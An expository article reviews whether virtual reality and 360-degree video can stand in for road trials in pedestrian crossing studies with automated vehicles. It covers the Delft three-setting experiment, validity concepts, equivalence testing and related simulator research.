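# Virtual reality and 360-degree video as substitutes for road trials of pedestrians and automated vehicles

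## How simulated crossing tests work and what validity means

A pedestrian simulator is an artificial street in which researchers study how people cross in front of traffic. The participant watches approaching cars on large screens or in a headset (a head-worn display that shows a scene all round the wearer and follows head movement) and responds as if standing at a real kerb, and the equipment records the response. Road-safety researchers use simulators to study children and older people. Over the past decade, simulators have also become common for studying automated vehicles, meaning vehicles that drive themselves or that the participant believes drive themselves. Schneider and Bengler (2020), in *Virtually the same?*, found that about two thirds of the tasks in pedestrian simulators concerned street crossing, and that few studies had thoroughly checked the results against real streets.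 Such checks test validity, which is how well behaviour in front of a simulated car matches behaviour in front of a real one.

### One trial from start to finish

Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues (2021), in *Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments*, ran the same trial with real cars in a car park near Munich and with virtual cars in two simulators near Paris. The participant stands at the edge of a single lane, 4.8 m wide. Two cars approach from the right, one behind the other, at a steady 30 or 50 km/h. If the gap between the cars looks long enough to cross safely, the participant steps forward, and otherwise stays put. In the car park, the step breaks a light beam, which records the moment of the decision relative to the cars' positions. The cars then return to their starting point for the next trial.

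The gaps were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds. Each participant completed twenty trials in random order, with two repetitions of each combination of speed and gap at two speeds. Nobody walked across, so the researchers calculated where each person would have been if they had continued from the step into a crossing. They based this on the person's average walking time, measured beforehand over three leisurely walks and three rapid ones.

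In other studies, participants may press a button on a hand-held controller, say aloud whether they would go, or walk to the far side. Qi and Menozzi (2023), in *Investigating pedestrian crossing decision with autonomous cars in virtual reality*, point out that most field studies of automated vehicles have people signal with a gesture instead of crossing. This changes what the experiment measures, because a person who actually walks can hurry to make up for a tight gap. Several of Schneider's participants said they would normally do this.

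### Why the car is rarely real

*A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2021) lists the obstacles to road trials: working automated prototypes are expensive, rules may require a test driver on board, and participants could get hurt. This list is partly out of date, because companies such as Waymo now run cars on public streets with nobody at the wheel, but researchers have been slow to study vehicles in these conditions. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) examined 620 publications on external displays, which use lights, text or symbols on the outside of a vehicle to tell pedestrians what it will do. Ten of them dealt with vehicles in service or with on-road testing.

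Risk remains the hardest obstacle to road trials because it rules out the encounters that matter most for safety. A researcher can ask a volunteer to take one step towards a one-second gap in traffic, but not to walk through it. Real traffic also varies from trial to trial, whereas a simulated car can be programmed to brake at the same point for every participant.

Researchers therefore choose among several settings, each with drawbacks. On a public road they can watch genuine behaviour but control almost nothing. A test track, a closed road where real cars drive past participants, allows some control but is laborious. Schneider's team, for example, had a distance sensor on the bonnet of one car and adjusted the gap by hand. To study automation without an automated car, researchers may hide the driver, for instance inside a costume that looks like a car seat, so that the car seems to drive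 itself. Li, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Predicting Human Behavior in Interactions with Autonomous Systems*, consider this method highly realistic but slow and expensive, and note that a human driver makes the car's behaviour hard to reproduce.

A projection room (often called a CAVE) surrounds the participant with large screens and adjusts the picture to the participant's position. The room near Paris consisted of ten projection modules, each 1.88 by 2.55 m, which formed a corridor with up to 7 m to walk. Participants in such a room can see their own bodies, and Li and colleagues found no reports of simulator sickness, but the equipment is expensive and takes up a lot of space. A headset is cheaper and portable, but it narrows the field of view and may make walking less natural. It usually shows animated VR, a computer-generated street in which the viewer can move and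 the cars can react. It can also play 360-degree video, a film of a real street recorded in all directions from one fixed point. The street looks real, but the viewer can only look around, not walk into the scene.

### What the clock records

The basic quantity is the time gap, the seconds between two passing cars or between the pedestrian and the next car. Gap acceptance is the share of gaps of a given length that people take. Multiplying the time gap by the car's speed gives a distance, so a 3-second gap is 25 m long at 30 km/h and about 42 m long at 50 km/h. People may judge gaps by distance, although their safety depends on time. Someone who sets off whenever the next car is at least 30 m away allows 3.6 seconds at 30 km/h but only 2.2 seconds at 50 km/h.

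Time to collision is the distance between the car and the pedestrian's crossing line, divided by the car's current speed. A car 42 m away at 50 km/h has a time to collision of 3 seconds. The formula assumes constant speed, so it fits a braking car poorly. For example, a car that has slowed to 20 km/h and is 20 m away has a time to collision of 3.6 seconds, even if it is about to stop well short of the crossing.

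Crossing initiation time is how long a person takes to start crossing, counted from a moment defined separately in each study. Schneider and colleagues count from when the first car passes, so a person who steps out just before then gets a negative value. In studies of cars that give way, the count may start when the car stops.

Post-encroachment time is the margin left at the end, the seconds between the pedestrian leaving the car's path and the car arriving there. In a two-car trial it follows from the other quantities:

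post-encroachment time = time gap − crossing initiation time − time needed to clear the lane

Small differences in timing have a large effect on the margin. If a pedestrian has a 3-second gap, starts 0.3 seconds after the first car passes and takes 1.8 seconds to clear the lane, the margin is 3 − 0.3 − 1.8 = 0.9 seconds. With a 2-second gap, the same pedestrian would have a margin of −0.1 seconds, which means a collision. Starting 0.3 seconds before the first car has passed would raise the margin for the 3-second gap to 1.5 seconds.

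Small differences in instruments can also distort the comparison. In the car park, the participant's leg triggered the clock, while in the projection room the system tracked only the head. Schneider and colleagues had tracked the head, hips and feet of the headset group, and from those data they estimated a discrepancy of 98 milliseconds. They subtracted it from the initiation times in both simulators. Without this correction, participants would have seemed to react more slowly to virtual cars.

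Studies can also use the same name for measures that start at different moments. Tran, Parker and Tomitsch give the example of crossing time, which one team timed from when the car began to brake and another from when the pedestrian started walking. If a person waits 3 seconds after the car starts braking and then walks for 4, the first team would record a crossing time of 7 seconds and the second would record 4.

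### What the virtual studies measure

Tran, Parker and Tomitsch searched four databases up to November 2020 and kept 31 experiments on pedestrians and automated vehicles. All 31 used headsets. Thirty showed a computer-generated street and one used 360-degree video. Participants walked in 23 of the studies and answered aloud or with a controller in the other eight. Most teams combined what people did with what they reported. Questionnaires or ratings were used in 28 studies, data logged by the headset in 21, and interviews in 17. Twenty-four studies examined crossing behaviour, 12 examined whether people understood the car's message, 12 examined how safe they felt, and eight examined trust. The trust scores cannot be compared across studies because the teams used different questionnaires.

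In 29 of the 31 experiments, the pedestrian dealt with one car at a time. Traffic was one-way in 27, and nearly all were set in good weather and daylight. Only one study had a car that continually adapted its movement to the pedestrian's. In 22, the car sometimes gave way and sometimes drove on, so participants had to watch it. In five it always gave way, and one research team warned that participants might then come to expect this and step out immediately.

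Eighteen of the 31 papers did not give the width of the street, so readers cannot work out how long a pedestrian needed to cross it. Eighteen did not describe the car's driving behaviour, such as its braking, so nobody can drive a real car the same way to check the findings.

The count of 31 is now well out of date, though no later review repeats the same search. *A retrieval-augmented generation framework for synthesizing pedestrian–autonomous vehicle interaction research* (2026) describes a review of 52 experiments in virtual or extended reality, in which a language model extracted the details of each paper. Its search covered only journal articles from one database, and more than half of the 620 publications on external displays came out at conferences, so 52 probably understates the total by a good deal. *Analyzing the behaviors of pedestrians and cyclists in interactions with autonomous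 systems* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found 99 articles from 2014 to 2023, but it also included cyclists and experiments with real vehicles. The scenes studied had changed less than the number of studies. An early version of Li, Mao and colleagues' review covered the 64 articles the team had finished reading, and 88 per cent of those studies concerned crossing a road or intersection and 89 per cent involved a single pedestrian.

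### Physical and behavioural, absolute and relative

Physical validity is how closely the apparatus resembles the street. A headset that cuts off the edges of vision reduces it, as does a laboratory floor with no kerb to step down from. Behavioural validity is how closely people's behaviour in the simulator matches their behaviour on the road. Behavioural validity matters more for most purposes, and improving the apparatus does not necessarily improve it. Schneider and colleagues write that it is still unclear how behaviour depends on the match between simulated and real physical stimuli.

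A simulator has absolute behavioural validity when it gives the same values as the real road, and relative validity when it gives the same ordering or direction of effects. Suppose pedestrians on a road accept 20 per cent of 3-second gaps, 50 per cent of 4-second gaps and 90 per cent of 5-second gaps. A simulator that yields 10, 35 and 75 per cent has relative validity for gap length, because longer gaps attract more crossings in both places, but it lacks absolute validity because its percentages are too low. If the speed of the cars affected crossings in the simulator but not on the road, the same simulator would lack even relative validity for speed. It therefore means little to call a simulator "valid" without naming the measure and the question.

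Research on driving simulators, where this distinction has a longer history, suggests what to expect. Mullen, Charlton and colleagues (2011) concluded in *Simulator Validity*, from comparisons with on-road driving, that behaviour in the simulator approximates behaviour on the road but does not exactly replicate it. They considered this enough for most research and training, but advised on-road measurement wherever absolute values are needed. Similarly, in pedestrian studies, the correct ordering is enough for a designer comparing which of two displays gets people moving sooner, but an engineer who wants to know how short a gap people will step into needs accurate times in seconds.

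Ranking conditions in the same order as a road trial is a weaker requirement, but simulations may not meet it either. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch relay an observation from an earlier review that virtual studies tend to find clear benefits from external displays, whereas trials with physical prototypes and hidden drivers give more mixed results. The simulation may exaggerate the benefit, perhaps because a glowing sign stands out more on an empty virtual street. The difference may also come from the measures, since laboratory studies tend to time and score people's reactions while studies in real traffic often rely on ratings. The published literature cannot separate these explanations. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch considered pooling the results statistically but decided against it, partly because measures with the same label differed so much between studies. Finding out whether the simulation exaggerates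 the benefit requires an experiment that runs the same task with the same measures in both settings.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Experiments that compare behaviour in a simulator and on a real road usually end in a significance test, but finding no significant difference does not prove that the simulator matches the road. The test shows only how surprising the data would be if people behaved identically in both settings. A small or noisy experiment rarely produces surprising data, even when behaviour does differ.

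Suppose 15 people walk across a real street and 15 others cross its virtual copy, and the virtual group is slower by 0.10 metres per second on average. If walking speeds vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.20 m/s, the p-value is about 0.18, well above the customary threshold of 0.05, so the difference is not statistically significant. But the 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from 0.05 m/s faster in the simulator to 0.25 m/s slower. A difference of 0.25 m/s would matter on a road. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s clears 2.5 m in 1.8 seconds, but at 1.15 m/s needs 2.2 seconds, which reduces the 0.9-second margin of the earlier example to 0.5 seconds.

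Small samples may have hidden differences between real and virtual walking in some headset studies. *Assessing and enhancing the ecological validity of human locomotion in virtual reality* (2026), a review, reports one experiment that found no significant difference in walking speed between a laboratory and its virtual replica, and another in which people walked about 6 per cent more slowly in the headset, a difference of about 0.08 m/s at a walking speed of 1.4 m/s. The reviewers warn that samples of 12 to 21 people, as in the experiments that found walking nearly unchanged, can miss subtle but meaningful effects.

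An equivalence test assumes that two settings differ until the data show otherwise. Before collecting any data, the researchers state the largest difference they are prepared to ignore, called the margin. They then test two hypotheses, that people in the simulator are slower by at least the margin and that they are faster by at least the margin, and declare the settings equivalent only if the data reject both. With the usual 5 per cent threshold for each test, this means that the 90 per cent confidence interval must lie wholly inside the margin. With a margin of 0.08 m/s, the experiment with 15 people in each group fails because its interval reaches 0.22 m/s. With 200 people in each group and a difference of 0.04 m/s, the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.07 m/s, so the settings pass. An ordinary test on the same 400 people would find a significant difference (p is about 0.046). The two results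 are compatible because the difference is real but too small to matter.

The conclusion then depends on the margin, and choosing one takes judgement. The review of walking cites clinical studies in which the smallest change in walking speed that matters to patients ranges from 0.08 to 0.26 m/s. For road crossing, the margin should depend on how much time the pedestrian has to spare. Walking 0.08 m/s slower delays the pedestrian in the earlier example by about a tenth of a second, which may be tolerable when the safety margin is 0.9 seconds but not when it is 0.2. Researchers also have to choose the margin in advance, because one chosen afterwards can always be widened to fit the result.

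Tests of relative validity have the same problem, though it is less obvious. Researchers usually test whether an effect, such as that of speed, differs between road and simulator, and they treat a non-significant difference as encouraging. But in a simple design with four separate groups of equal size, detecting a difference between two effects takes four times as many people as detecting a single effect of the same size. Adding trials helps less than adding people, because one person's decisions resemble each other. Thirty participants with twenty trials each make 600 decisions, but these provide less information than 600 decisions by different people. According to Li and colleagues, these studies usually have 10 to 120 participants.

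In a larger comparison, *Differences in street crossing behavior between virtual and real environments*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) used motion capture to follow 179 people of various ages as they walked and ran across a real road, a spacious virtual copy and a cramped one. Speed, stride length and path differed between the real and virtual crossings, but limb angles did not differ significantly. That result is stronger evidence of similarity with 179 people than it would be with 15, but showing that the limbs moved alike requires a test against a set margin, in degrees, within which differences count as negligible. In the spacious virtual street, people walked straight for about the first 2.8 m and then began to drift, so Zou and colleagues recommend walks no longer than that, which is less than the typical 3.5 m width of a single traffic lane in Britain or Germany.

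## One street in Delft tested live, in 360-degree video and in animated VR

In February and March 2019, two master's students at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands had each participant judge an approaching car on a real street, in a 360-degree video of that street and in an animated copy of it. Rakshit Agarwal used the data to test whether the simulated streets could replace the real one, and found almost no significant differences between the settings. Barendse (2019), in *External Human-Machine Interfaces on Autonomous Vehicles*, used the same data to study how a text display on the car affected people's decisions, and found several large differences between the settings. The two accounts can be reconciled by looking at what the headsets showed and what the students measured.

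### What a 360-degree recording keeps and loses

The car in a 360-degree video is real, so its bonnet dips when it brakes and its windscreen reflects the sky. The video also shows the street's real houses and trees in the light on the day of filming. In an animated street, somebody has to model and program all of this.

The film also holds constant much that varies on a real street. The car repeats what it did on the day of filming, so it cannot brake when a viewer steps forward. The picture responds only to turns of the head, so when a viewer takes a step, the whole street moves with them. On a real pavement, a step to the side makes a nearby lamp post slide past the houses behind it, which helps people judge distance. Everyone sees the street from the height of the camera, 1.80 m in Delft, however tall they are. Viewers who look down do not see their own legs or feet.

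The Delft camera filmed from a single viewpoint, whereas some cameras film a separate view for each eye. A person's eyes sit about 6 cm apart, and the slight difference between their views gives a sense of depth. For a car 50 m away, the directions from the two eyes differ by only 0.07 degrees, so the film loses little. The loss matters more for the kerb and the far edge of the lane, which are much closer.

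With a distant car, the larger problem is sharpness. According to the specifications in Barendse's appendix, the camera's picture was at most 3,840 pixels wide, and those pixels have to cover the full circle:

3,840 pixels ÷ 360 degrees ≈ 10.7 pixels per degree

A car 1.8 m wide takes up about 2.06 degrees of the view at 50 m, so it is 22 pixels wide in the film. People with normal eyesight can separate details about a sixtieth of a degree apart, so they could distinguish some 120 details across the same car on the real street. At 100 m the filmed car is 11 pixels wide. People judge an approaching car partly by how fast its image grows, and at 30 km/h the car takes a second to grow from 11 pixels to 12. From 50 m, it grows from 22 pixels to 26 in a second, which is easier to see.

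Words on the car are even harder to read. The Delft car had a panel 0.8 m wide on its front, which covers about 10 pixels at 50 m. A four-letter word filling the panel has between two and three pixels per letter at that distance, too few for anyone to read, although a change from red to green would still be visible. At 10 m the panel covers 49 pixels and the word becomes legible. Some participants told the students that they had relied mostly on the colour.

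The animated street was no sharper than the film. It ran in an Oculus Rift, which has 1,080 pixels per eye across a 110-degree field of view, or about 10 pixels per degree. The film ran on a phone in a Samsung Gear VR, which displays about 13 pixels per degree, so the camera limited the film's sharpness. In both simulations, participants saw a distant car in much less detail than on the real street. Barendse lists this as a limitation of the study.

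The animated street could have made up for this by letting people walk and giving them a virtual body, but participants stood still in all three settings and saw no virtual legs in either headset condition. The video and the animation therefore differed mostly in their images.

### The street, the car and the button

The students closed off 225 m of the Heertjeslaan, a two-lane road in Delft with a pavement on one side and no pedestrian crossing. The 30 participants were all students living in the Netherlands, 23 men and seven women, and their average age was 25. Twenty-eight returned for a second session in the laboratory and so completed all three settings.

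A human drove the car, a Toyota Prius, holding the steering wheel at the bottom, out of the participants' sight, and avoiding eye contact. The panel on the front could show WAIT in red and WALK in green, show DRIVE in red and BRAKE in green, or stay blank. The animated street had the same dimensions as the real one and included copies of the car, the traffic cones and the van that stood behind the participants.

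Participants first estimated how far away the car was when the driver parked it at six distances between 10 and 100 m. Next, the car approached at 20, 30, 40 or 50 km/h, and participants estimated its speed when it was 50 m away. In the last task, they held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross, and could press it again if they changed their minds after letting go.

The last task had six trials in each setting, all with the car approaching at 30 km/h. In three of them it drove past, and in the other three it stopped for six seconds and drove on. Each group of three contained one trial with WAIT and WALK, one with DRIVE and BRAKE and one with a blank panel. When the car was going to stop, the text turned green once the car was 50 m from the participant.

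The students did not allow participants to cross the road, so people on the real pavement were about as safe as people in a headset. The experiment compared how they judged a car but did not test whether they would step out in front of one. Barendse acknowledges that people who actually move might accept different gaps.

### Distance and speed

On the real street, the average distance estimate was accurate to within 1 m at every distance up to 63 m, and was 104 m for a car 100 m away. In the 360-degree video, people tended to guess too high. Their average estimate for a car 25 m away was 31 m, compared with 24 m on the street. In animated VR, the average estimate for a car 63 m away was 75 m, compared with 62 m on the street.

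None of these differences between settings was statistically significant, but with 28 participants and such varied guesses, a real difference of several metres could easily have gone undetected. For the car at 25 m, the standard deviation in the film was 21 m. Traffic cones also stood beside the road at the six distances. The students did not tell participants how far away the cones were, but anyone who had settled on a distance for a cone could have repeated it in the next setting, which would make the settings look more alike than they were.

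The speed estimates were less scattered. The table shows the average guess in km/h.

| Actual speed | Real street | 360-degree video | Animated VR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 15.3 | 18.2 | 16.8 |
| 30 km/h | 26.4 | 28.9 | 24.8 |
| 40 km/h | 33.6 | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| 50 km/h | 45.1 | 50.0 | 47.0 |

People underestimated the speed of the real car by about 4 to 6 km/h. Their estimates were most accurate in the 360-degree video, but a simulator is valid if people behave in it as they do on the road, errors included. By that standard, animated VR did better at all four speeds. Its average estimates were within 2 km/h of the street averages, whereas those for the video were 2.5 to 5.5 km/h higher. The only significant difference was between the video and animated VR at 30 km/h.

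### When people let go of the button

Barendse used the button to measure the accepted gap, which is the car's distance when the participant first let go, and the time to collision at that moment. Barendse also counted how often the participant pressed or released the button over the last 75 m of the approach, and calculated the share of those 75 m during which the button was down.

The table covers the trials in which the car drove past. Each figure is an average of the means Barendse reports for the three displays, and the last column gives the p-value for the effect of the setting.

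| Measure | Real street | 360-degree video | Animated VR | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the car at first release | 50 m | 44 m | 38 m | < 0.001 |
| Time to collision at first release | 6.9 s | 5.7 s | 4.6 s | < 0.001 |
| Changes between pressed and released | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.0 | < 0.001 |
| Share of the last 75 m that felt safe | 42% | 44% | 49% | 0.085 |

People gave up on crossing earliest in front of the real car and latest in front of the animated one, with 360-degree video in between. The difference between the street and animated VR was 12 m. A car at 30 km/h covers that distance in 1.4 seconds, more than half the 2.5 seconds a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s needs to cross a lane 3.5 m wide. A designer who used the animated VR figure to judge when pedestrians stop feeling safe would think them bolder than they were on the street.

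People let go of the button earlier on the street than in animated VR, but some then pressed it again, which helps explain why the share of the approach that felt safe differed only slightly, and not significantly, between settings. In animated VR, people first let go with the car 38.4 m away, so they had held the button for 36.6 of the 75 m, or 49 per cent. The measured share was also 49 per cent, so hardly anyone pressed again before the car had passed. On the street, letting go at 50.4 m would give a share of only 33 per cent, but the measured share was 42 per cent. The extra 9 points, nearly 7 m, must come from people who pressed again after letting go. The number of changes is consistent with this, at about one per trial in animated VR and almost two on the street.

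People on the street stopped feeling safe earlier, but some later felt safe again, and the share adds both safe stretches together. The share still ranks the settings in the same order as the accepted gap. Agarwal scored the task with a gap acceptance ratio, which appears to be much closer to the share than to the moment of first release. If so, both students were right about their own measures, and "no significant difference in gap acceptance" means only that the ratio was too blunt, or the group too small, to show a difference that is plain in another summary of the button presses. Showing that the settings match would have required an equivalence test.

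Some of the numbers need correcting for the real car's speed. Dividing the average distance on the street by the average time to collision gives about 26 km/h, while the same division for animated VR gives exactly the intended 30. The division is rough, but it suggests that the real car often drove more slowly than planned, which would account for about 0.8 of the 2.3 seconds between the two times to collision. It does not explain the 12 m difference in distance, because a slower car leaves more time at any given distance and should, if anything, have encouraged people to hold on for longer.

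The position of the real car came from a satellite receiver accurate to about 2.5 m. For the film, the students also had to match the receiver's log to the first frame in which the car moved, and the film headset had no wired connection to the computer that recorded the button. A half-second error in lining these up would shift the car by about 4 m, a large part of the 6 m difference between the film and the street. The difference between the street and animated VR is more secure, though an error in the car's position could also make a button press just after the car passed look like a change of mind just before it passed.

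### A car that stops

The trials with a stopping car are harder to compare because the real and animated cars braked differently. The real car was meant to start braking about 25 m from the participant and stop 4.5 m away. The animated car started braking at 20 m and stopped at 6 m. From 30 km/h, the real car would take about 4.9 seconds to stop and the animated one 3.3 seconds, so the animated car braked later and harder.

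In these trials Barendse reports a time to collision of about 17 seconds on the street and in the film and 12 seconds in animated VR, and the effect of the setting was again significant. A car 42 m away at 30 km/h would arrive in 5 seconds, so these figures must include the braking and the six-second stop. They therefore depend on how the car was programmed as well as on the participant's judgement, and the 5-second difference is weak evidence on whether people trusted the animated car more.

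Every participant who watched the 360-degree video saw the same recording of each condition, so anything odd about that one drive affects all the answers. On the street, each participant saw a separate drive, so small variations in speed and braking average out over 30 people.

This may have happened in the trials where the car stopped with a blank panel. Barendse also calculated the share of time, rather than distance, for which people felt safe. On the street they felt safe 40 per cent of the time with a blank panel, 45 per cent with DRIVE and BRAKE and 52 per cent with WAIT and WALK, so the texts seemed to help. In the film the blank panel had the highest figure, 81 per cent, compared with 60 and 63 per cent for the texts. Animated VR gave the same order as the street, but the figures differed little, ranging from 52 to 56 per cent.

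A researcher with only the film and this measure would have concluded that the texts made people feel safe for less of the time in front of a car that was giving way, so the film lacked relative validity on this measure. Barendse suspects that small differences in the car's speed distort any measure based on time, which fits the idea that one unusual recording produced the result. Filming several drives for each condition and showing them to different participants would have tested this.

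The measure based on distance gave more consistent results. When the car stopped, WAIT and WALK raised the share of the approach that felt safe by 15 percentage points on the street, 15 in 360-degree video and 9 in animated VR. When the car drove past, the same text lowered the share by 10, 6 and 8 points respectively. These changes were in the right direction in all three settings. Barendse found no significant evidence that the size of the effect depended on the setting, although 28 people is a small sample for detecting such a difference. DRIVE and BRAKE did about as well as WAIT and WALK when the car stopped. When it drove past, they lowered the share by about 4 points in both simulations and left it almost unchanged on the street.

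### What participants said about the three settings

After the button task in each setting, participants answered six questions about presence, the feeling of being in a place, on a scale from 1 to 7. The total scores, out of 42, were 29.1 for the street, 28.6 for the film and 25.0 for animated VR, and did not differ significantly. When each question was tested separately, scores differed clearly only on whether participants remembered the place as images they had seen or as somewhere they had visited. These scores were 5.1 for the street, 5.2 for the film and 4.0 for animated VR (p = 0.009). The p-value is slightly above 0.0083, which would be the threshold under a strict correction for testing six questions.

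People who had just stood beside the real street gave an average of 5.2 out of 7 when asked how strongly they had felt that they were at a road. That is oddly low for a real one, so this measure of presence may be unable to distinguish real settings from virtual ones.

Participants also said how they thought the car was driving, and Barendse scored the answers from 1 for fully manual to 4 for fully automated. With a blank panel, the scores were 2.0 on the street, 2.1 in animated VR and 3.0 on film. The street and the film had the same Prius and the same kind of driver, but the film possibly hid the driver, because a head 15 cm wide covers only about nine pixels at 10 m and fewer further away. This might help researchers who want participants to believe a vehicle is automated, but it also means that the film changed what kind of vehicle people thought they were facing.

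### The live task always came first

The students varied the order of the settings for the distance and speed tasks, but only partly for the button task. Everyone did the button task on the street first, between 19 and 21 February, and did the film and animated versions in the laboratory one to two and a half weeks later. By then, participants had seen the car stop or drive past six times, and they knew that it did nothing else and that the text had always been right.

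This practice could easily make people more relaxed, which would lead them to hold the button for longer. They did hold it for longer in the simulations than on the street, so the experiment cannot show how much of the 12 m comes from animated VR and how much from familiarity. Starting half of the participants in the laboratory would have separated the two effects.

The order of the film and animated versions varied between participants, so this problem affects them less. The 6 m difference between them is therefore better evidence that the type of simulation matters, although the timing in the film is uncertain. The order also cannot explain why the car looked more automated on film than in animated VR.

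During the outdoor session, each participant did the distance and speed tasks both on the pavement and in a headset inside the van, then went out to do the button task, so some came to the street straight from a headset. Two participants reported the highest level of eye strain, difficulty focusing and blurred vision after the street test. Barendse thinks these symptoms may be left over from the headset, in which case the street is not a perfectly clean baseline either.

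Because the same people took part in all three settings, the makeup of the sample matters less for comparing the settings than for judging who the results apply to. Participants were young, mostly male, and at a technical university. The experiment provides no evidence about children or older people, who may judge speed and distance differently and may find a headset more confusing.

Despite these problems, the Delft experiment is useful because it also measured how the same people responded to a real car. Barendse repeats Agarwal's conclusion that the simulated streets were realistic enough for studying pedestrians and automated vehicles. The data support that conclusion for studies of whether a WAIT or WALK text changes how safe people feel, if the researcher measures this over distance, but not for studies of the distance at which people stop feeling safe.

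### Film without a road to compare it with

Another Delft group had meanwhile used only 360-degree video. In *Studying pedestrians’ crossing behavior when interacting with automated vehicles using virtual reality* (2019), Nuñez Velasco, Farah and colleagues showed 55 people aged 21 to 37 short films of a street on the university campus and asked after each one whether they would cross.

The films showed either a Volvo or a small automated shuttle, driving at 10 or 20 km/h, with or without a zebra crossing. Each film ended 2 or 4 seconds before the vehicle would have reached the crossing. The team used editing software to add a green or red sign to the shuttle in some films, which made 32 combinations. Each trial began with film from a camera moving towards the crossing at 1.4 m/s, to imitate walking up to the kerb.

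The team needed short gaps because a vehicle further away would have looked too blurred on camera, according to *Should I Stop or Should I Cross?* (Núñez Velasco, 2021), a dissertation that includes the study. A 7-second gap at 30 km/h would have put the car 58 m away, where it would be about 19 pixels wide with this type of camera. Earlier research had put the shortest gap that people typically accept at 5 to 9 seconds, so the experiment tested gaps shorter than those at which pedestrians usually hesitate.

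Participants said they would cross in 55 per cent of the trials. This is surprisingly high, because crossing the 8 m street at 1.4 m/s takes 5.7 seconds, longer than either gap. Some people may have expected such a slow vehicle to give way, especially at a zebra crossing. Others may have said they would cross when in practice they would have waited. The team concedes that the lack of consequences may have allowed unsafe decisions that people would not make on a real road. Without a live condition, there is no way to tell how many of the "yes" answers were of this kind.

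The zebra crossing and the longer gap made people more willing to cross. The type of vehicle made no measurable difference, though participants who recognised the shuttle as automated were less willing to cross in general. The green sign roughly doubled the odds of crossing (the number of "yes" answers for each "no"), and the red sign reduced them by about a third.

People were less willing to cross in front of a vehicle travelling at 10 km/h than one travelling at 20 km/h, with odds 0.39 times as high. Someone who would cross half the time in front of the faster vehicle would cross about 28 per cent of the time in front of the slower one. This was because the team had fixed the gap in seconds, so the slower vehicle was closer when the film ended. With a 4-second gap, it was 11 m away, compared with 22 m for the faster one. When the analysis used distance instead of time, the effect of speed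 was no longer significant.

The study included a vehicle at 10 km/h with a 4-second gap and one at 20 km/h with a 2-second gap. Both were 11 m away, but the first left twice as much time. The analysis suggests that people treated them much alike. This is plausible, because pedestrians on real roads may also judge by distance. But a coarse film from one viewpoint, lasting only seconds, gives people little chance to judge speed, and may make them rely on distance more than they would on a street.

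Nuñez Velasco and colleagues cite presence scores, low sickness rates and agreement with earlier studies as evidence for the method. Two of the 55 participants stopped because they felt unwell. The researchers call the average presence score, 4.59 out of 7, high in the abstract but moderate in the results section. The questions about adaptation and immersion scored 5.26, and those about interface quality only 2.67.

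These scores show that most people tolerated the headset and felt fairly involved, and that the picture and controls were the weakest part. They are not evidence that a person who says "yes" in the headset would also cross on the street. They are also hard to interpret because nobody filled in the questionnaire after standing at the real crossing. In the later Delft experiment, which used a different questionnaire, the real street averaged only 4.8 out of 7, so a score of 4.6 might be nearly as good as reality or might mean very little.

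Núñez Velasco later used the same kind of film with 47 cyclists and took the similar results as confirmation that the method suits this research. But two film studies can agree because they share the same weaknesses, and only a comparison with a road trial can rule that out.

### Adding sounds and virtual vehicles to the film

Researchers at the University of Sydney have tried to overcome the fact that film shows only what already exists. In *Virtual Urban Field Studies*, Dongas, Grace and colleagues (2023) filmed a real automated research vehicle in a space it shared with pedestrians and cyclists, then added artificial warning sounds. In two kinds of film, the vehicle steered round the camera or stopped in front of it by itself. In a third, it seemed about to hit the viewer. To film this, a person drove the vehicle towards the camera and braked at the last moment, which an ethics committee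 would not allow with a volunteer in the camera's place.

The recording was better than the ones in Delft in several ways. The camera filmed a separate picture for each eye at 120 frames per second instead of 24, and a 32-channel microphone captured the direction of each sound. But each eye's picture was still 3,840 pixels wide. If those pixels cover the full circle, a car 50 m away is again only about 22 pixels wide, though it now has some depth.

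Forty-eight people watched the films. Each film paused just before the vehicle's intention became visible, and participants predicted whether it would steer away, stop or hit them. Twelve heard only the natural sounds of the place and could not tell the three cases apart, so any success in the group with the artificial sounds had to come from those sounds and not from clues in the picture.

Dongas and colleagues also measured presence, which they propose as a test of whether such a film can stand in for the real place. On a five-point scale, the sense of being physically there averaged 3.9 with the added sounds and 3.6 without them, which was not a significant difference. The team concluded that the artificial sounds had not damaged the experience. With 12 people in one group and 36 in the other, the study could have missed a modest loss, although the average was higher with the sounds. More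 than nine in ten participants knew the place from their daily lives, which may have helped them feel that they were there. Scores might be lower among people who had never visited it.

Other researchers in Sydney have placed computer-generated objects in filmed streets. In one study, 18 people saw a drone that advised them when to cross a busy road, and in another, 25 people met a virtual automated vehicle in a pedestrian zone. Many participants described the scenes as realistic and said that they recognised their own surroundings. This method also lets designers change a display without filming the street again.

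A computer-generated vehicle added to 360-degree video typically does not fit the scene perfectly, because the film is a flat picture stretched over the inside of a sphere, whereas the vehicle has a position in three dimensions. The vehicle's size can stop matching the film as it approaches, and three people felt that it was not quite standing on the ground. This matters for crossing research because people judge a car's distance partly by where it meets the road. In principle, the added vehicle could also brake in response to the viewer, but the viewer still could not step off the kerb. In these studies people pressed a button or described their thoughts aloud, and some said they would have liked to move around.

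## A single approaching car in daylight and in a headset

In Delft, people felt safe for longer in front of an animated car than in front of a real one, but they had always met the real car first. Two researchers near Munich avoided this fixed order by starting half of their participants in the headset. They also drove the cars at three speeds, so their data give some evidence of what people were judging when they gave up on crossing.

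### How a growing image shows the time left

As a car approaches, it fills a larger angle of the pedestrian's view. While the car is still some way off and coming almost straight at the viewer, the angle is roughly

image angle ≈ width of the car ÷ distance

The result is in radians, and one radian is about 57.3 degrees. The angle doubles each time the distance halves, so it grows slowly at first and very fast at the end. Its rate of growth is the car's width times its speed, divided by the square of the distance. Dividing the angle by this rate cancels out the width and leaves distance divided by speed, which is the time to collision:

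time to collision ≈ image angle ÷ rate of growth of the image angle

In principle, a pedestrian can see how many seconds remain before the car arrives without knowing its size, distance or speed.

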